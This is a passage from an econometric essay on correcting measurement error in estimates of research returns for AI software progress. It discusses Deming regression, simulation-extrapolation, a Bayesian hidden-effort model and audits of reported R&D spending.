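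δ = var(error in progress) / var(error in the proxy)

The analyst first removes the parts of progress and the proxy that log A explains. If s_yy and s_ww are the variances of what remains and s_wy is their covariance, then

λ = [s_yy − δs_ww + √((s_yy − δs_ww)² + 4δs_wy²)] / (2s_wy)

A very large δ gives the direct slope, and a δ close to zero gives the inverted slope from reverse regression. The value of δ thus determines where the estimate falls between the earlier bounds. The next table applies this method to Stockfish, using the partial R² of 0.09. These are rough calculations, not published results.

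| δ | λ | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.87 |

Setting δ to 1 is reasonable for two instruments of the same type, but here it would more than double the published r. The "error" in progress has to include luck and every other cause of progress, as well as mistakes in the Elo ratings. Calculating δ from the accuracy of the ratings alone would make δ far too small and λ far too large.

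Deming regression is a poor fit for this problem because it requires δ, the ratio of the two error variances. A chemist can find both variances by running each blood sample twice, but nobody can rerun two weeks of chess research to see how much of its success was luck. An analyst who knows the variance of the proxy's errors doesn't need δ anyway, because they can calculate κ directly.

### Simulation-extrapolation

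The statisticians Cook and Stefanski introduced simulation-extrapolation in 1994. The idea is to make the proxy worse on purpose, see how quickly the estimate deteriorates, and trace the pattern back to a proxy with no error. It requires an estimate of the variance of the errors already in the proxy, and then proceeds in four steps:

1. Add computer-generated noise to the proxy, with half the variance of the existing errors, and fit the model again.
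2. Repeat this many times with fresh noise and average the estimates.
3. Do the same with larger amounts of noise.
4. Plot the averages against the total error variance, fit a curve, and extend it to zero.

In an invented example, the true λ is 1 and κ is 0.5.

| Total error variance (original = 1) | Average estimate of λ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.25 |

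Extending a straight line to zero gives 0.60, and extending a quadratic curve gives 0.75. Only a curve of the right form, a constant divided by the sum of a constant and the error variance, reaches 1. The choice of curve matters less when there is less noise. If κ is 0.8, for example, the quadratic gives 0.97.

For an ordinary regression, this method is a slow way of dividing by κ, but it also works for models where the least-squares formula is only approximate, such as the Stockfish model. Erdil and colleagues published their code, so an analyst could add noise to the Fishtest counts and rerun the maximum likelihood fit. If κ is 0.73 and the least-squares formula is about right, doubling the error variance should lower the estimate of r from 0.83 to about 0.70. A much smaller fall would mean the earlier corrections for Stockfish were too large.

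Analysts can't use the simulation to find out how much error the original counts contain. Two analysts who assumed different amounts would get different answers from equally smooth curves. The added noise must also resemble the real errors. If the real errors last for weeks and the simulated ones change daily, the simulated errors will largely average out within each two-week interval and the correction will be too small.

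### A model with hidden effort

A Bayesian model can treat true effort as a hidden series and estimate it together with λ and β. For AI, the proxies might be published authors, laboratory staff, and research spending adjusted for prices. With t for the year and j for the proxy, the equations are

progress: y_t = c − βa_t + λx_t + e_t

software: a_(t+1) = a_t + exp(y_t)

effort: x_(t+1) = x_t + g + h_t

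proxies: w_jt = s_j + x_t + d_j t + u_jt

The first two lines are the Jones law, with time measured in years. In the third, effort grows by g a year on average, with random departures h_t. In the last line, each proxy has its own scale s_j, drift d_j and random error u_jt. Effort has no natural units, so the analyst sets one of the scales to zero. A similar equation can allow for errors in measured efficiency.

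The analyst gives each unknown a prior distribution, which describes what values are plausible before seeing the data. A computer then draws many combinations of parameters and effort paths, and keeps them in proportion to the prior and to how well they explain the observed series. Each combination implies a value of r, and the result is the distribution of these values. That distribution reflects uncertainty about reliability, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a single κ.

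Erdil and colleagues already use this kind of sampling for computer vision, so adding the hidden series would be a fairly small change to their program.

A model with several proxies wouldn't solve drift error, because the data can identify how the proxies drift relative to one another but not a drift they all share. Suppose true effort grows k log points a year faster than the model estimates. Subtracting k from every drift d_j leaves the predicted proxies the same. If software has grown steadily, raising β by λk/g_A and adjusting the constant c leaves predicted progress the same too. Both versions fit equally well, but 1/r is higher by k/g_A in the second.

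The prior on shared drift therefore determines the estimate of r. With Tadepalli's growth rates of 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for staff, a prior centred on no drift gives an r of about 1.07. Someone who thinks the proxies all grow 0.2 too slowly, because they miss the work of AI agents, would get 0.87. Someone who thinks they grow 0.2 too fast, because they count sales staff and derivative papers, would get 1.39.

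An analyst can also understate the uncertainty by accident, by assuming that the proxies drift independently. If ten proxies have independent drifts, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimated growth of effort will have an uncertainty of only about 0.06. If the drifts also have a common part with a standard deviation of 0.2, the uncertainty is 0.21, and adding more proxies barely reduces it. A common part is more believable, since author counts and staff counts both leave out AI agents.

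Erdil and colleagues recommend wide priors unless there are good independent reasons for narrower ones. That is sensible for parameters the data can narrow down, but a longer series does not narrow a wide prior on shared drift. Even a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 would give r a range of 0.73 to 1.97, before allowing for any other uncertainty.

### Checks on reported research spending

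Bronwyn Hall and William Long made one of the few direct comparisons of research measures in 1999. American companies report their research spending to a government survey, and those with publicly traded shares also report it to investors in annual filings called 10-Ks. Hall and Long compared the two for 1991 and 1992. According to the National Research Council's *Measuring Research and Development Expenditures in the U.S. Economy* (2005), they found three kinds of discrepancy:

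- **Timing:** some reports covered a company's financial year and others the calendar year.
- **Coverage:** the reports differed on whether to include research done abroad.
- **Definition:** companies counted different activities as research, sometimes unintentionally.

The survey's definition covered only the hard sciences and engineering, according to a summary of the project on Grantome, a database of research grants. Hall and Long interviewed a few companies about the differences in definition, but could not produce detailed tables by industry and cause because of confidentiality. Their comparison is therefore a better guide to the kinds of error than to the size of κ.

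*In-Process R&D (IPRD) Write-off Misclassifications In Compustat* (Paff, 2006), a study of a commercial database that compiles company accounts, reports the conclusion that the filings were the best practical benchmark, because accountants had worked hard to follow the rules consistently. *Industrial Research and Innovation Indicators* (National Research Council, 1997) records that participants at an earlier workshop were less sure, and were concerned that companies have an incentive to impress shareholders. It also notes that different departments often prepare the two reports.

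Errors also enter when someone copies the figures. Paff cites a check of the same database that found discrepancies in research spending for 30% of the companies tested in 1972. Another check, of 200 companies in 1981, found no errors in total assets but a 34.5% error rate for one item, apparently depreciation.

Paff's sample had 57 Californian drug and software companies from 1994 to 1999. About 12% of the observations involved write-offs for unfinished research acquired with another company, and in 38% of those cases the database wrongly counted the write-off as current research spending. These mistakes affected only about 4.6% of all observations, but they were not classical error, because they always overstated research spending and always followed an acquisition.

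Paff estimated how strongly research spending responds to tax credits and found larger effects with the database than with the original filings. Spending was the outcome in these regressions, so purely random errors in the database should not have biased the estimates. Unless the difference was due to chance, the errors were related to the tax variable.

*A comparison of Census/NSF R&D data vs. Compustat R&D data* (1989), by Bean and Guerard, found that switching between the Census/NSF and Compustat figures made no significant difference to their financial models overall, though it did for certain industries and years.

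Official figures can even move in opposite directions. Between 1998 and 2003, the federal research money that American companies reported spending fell from $22.1 billion to $20.7 billion a year, while the money that federal agencies reported committing to companies rose from $32.0 billion to $33.9 billion. The sign of a growth ratio would therefore depend on which series was in the denominator. Part of the gap is legitimate, because companies often spend money in a later year than agencies commit it.

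### Applying these checks to AI laboratories

The three kinds of discrepancy should all occur at AI laboratories. A laboratory's financial year may not match the period of an efficiency estimate, its research may take place in several countries, and its definition of research may include product work. Definitions may also fit worse as companies grow. The National Research Council cites a survey of research directors in which the largest firms disagreed with the government's categories because they thought the definition of development was too narrow. If the error is related to a laboratory's size, it would not be classical in a series that follows the laboratory as it grows from a hundred employees to several thousand.

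The apparent accuracy of company accounts doesn't extend to outsiders' estimates of laboratory staff and compute. Hall and Long were confident in the filings because of accounting rules, which those estimates don't follow. Both of the reports they compared also came from the same companies, so if a company misunderstood what counts as research, the error could affect both reports and not show up as a discrepancy. Close agreement would show that companies report spending consistently, but not that spending measures effort.

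A reliability from one set of data may also be wrong for another, even if the errors are the same size. Suppose reported spending is typically wrong by 20%. If spending varies so much between companies that its logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, the reliability of a comparison between them is 0.99. In the earlier example of a single laboratory, errors of the same size gave a reliability of 0.2 once the trend was removed. An analyst who applied the companies' reliability of 0.99 to the laboratory would make almost no correction, when λ should be multiplied by five.

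Tax records may be a better source. For its survey, Canada's statistical office takes figures directly from tax records for about 85% of companies doing research, and sends larger companies a questionnaire that asks for research staff in full-time equivalents. Comparable records for AI laboratories would let analysts check headcounts, though companies might still count other work as research to claim more tax relief.

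### Corrections in published estimates for AI

No published estimate of r for AI appears to be corrected for reliability. Erdil and colleagues discuss measurement problems at length, but in their estimation methods they assume that the analyst has already solved them. Ho and Whitfill describe the gaps in their proxies and say that it isn't clear how best to adjust for them. Cunningham and colleagues use a single value for the growth rate of effort. Tadepalli comes closest by drawing that growth rate from a range, which works much like a prior on drift but doesn't model random error.

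Correcting for random error would change most of these estimates little, because they are growth ratios or close to it, and random error has only a small effect on growth ratios over a long period. Allowing for drift would matter more. If the growth of author counts in computer vision could be off by 0.2 log points a year in either direction, the 90% interval for r would widen from 0.82–2.42 to roughly 0.7–3.0.

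Stockfish is the exception, because its r comes from short-run variation in noisy test counts.
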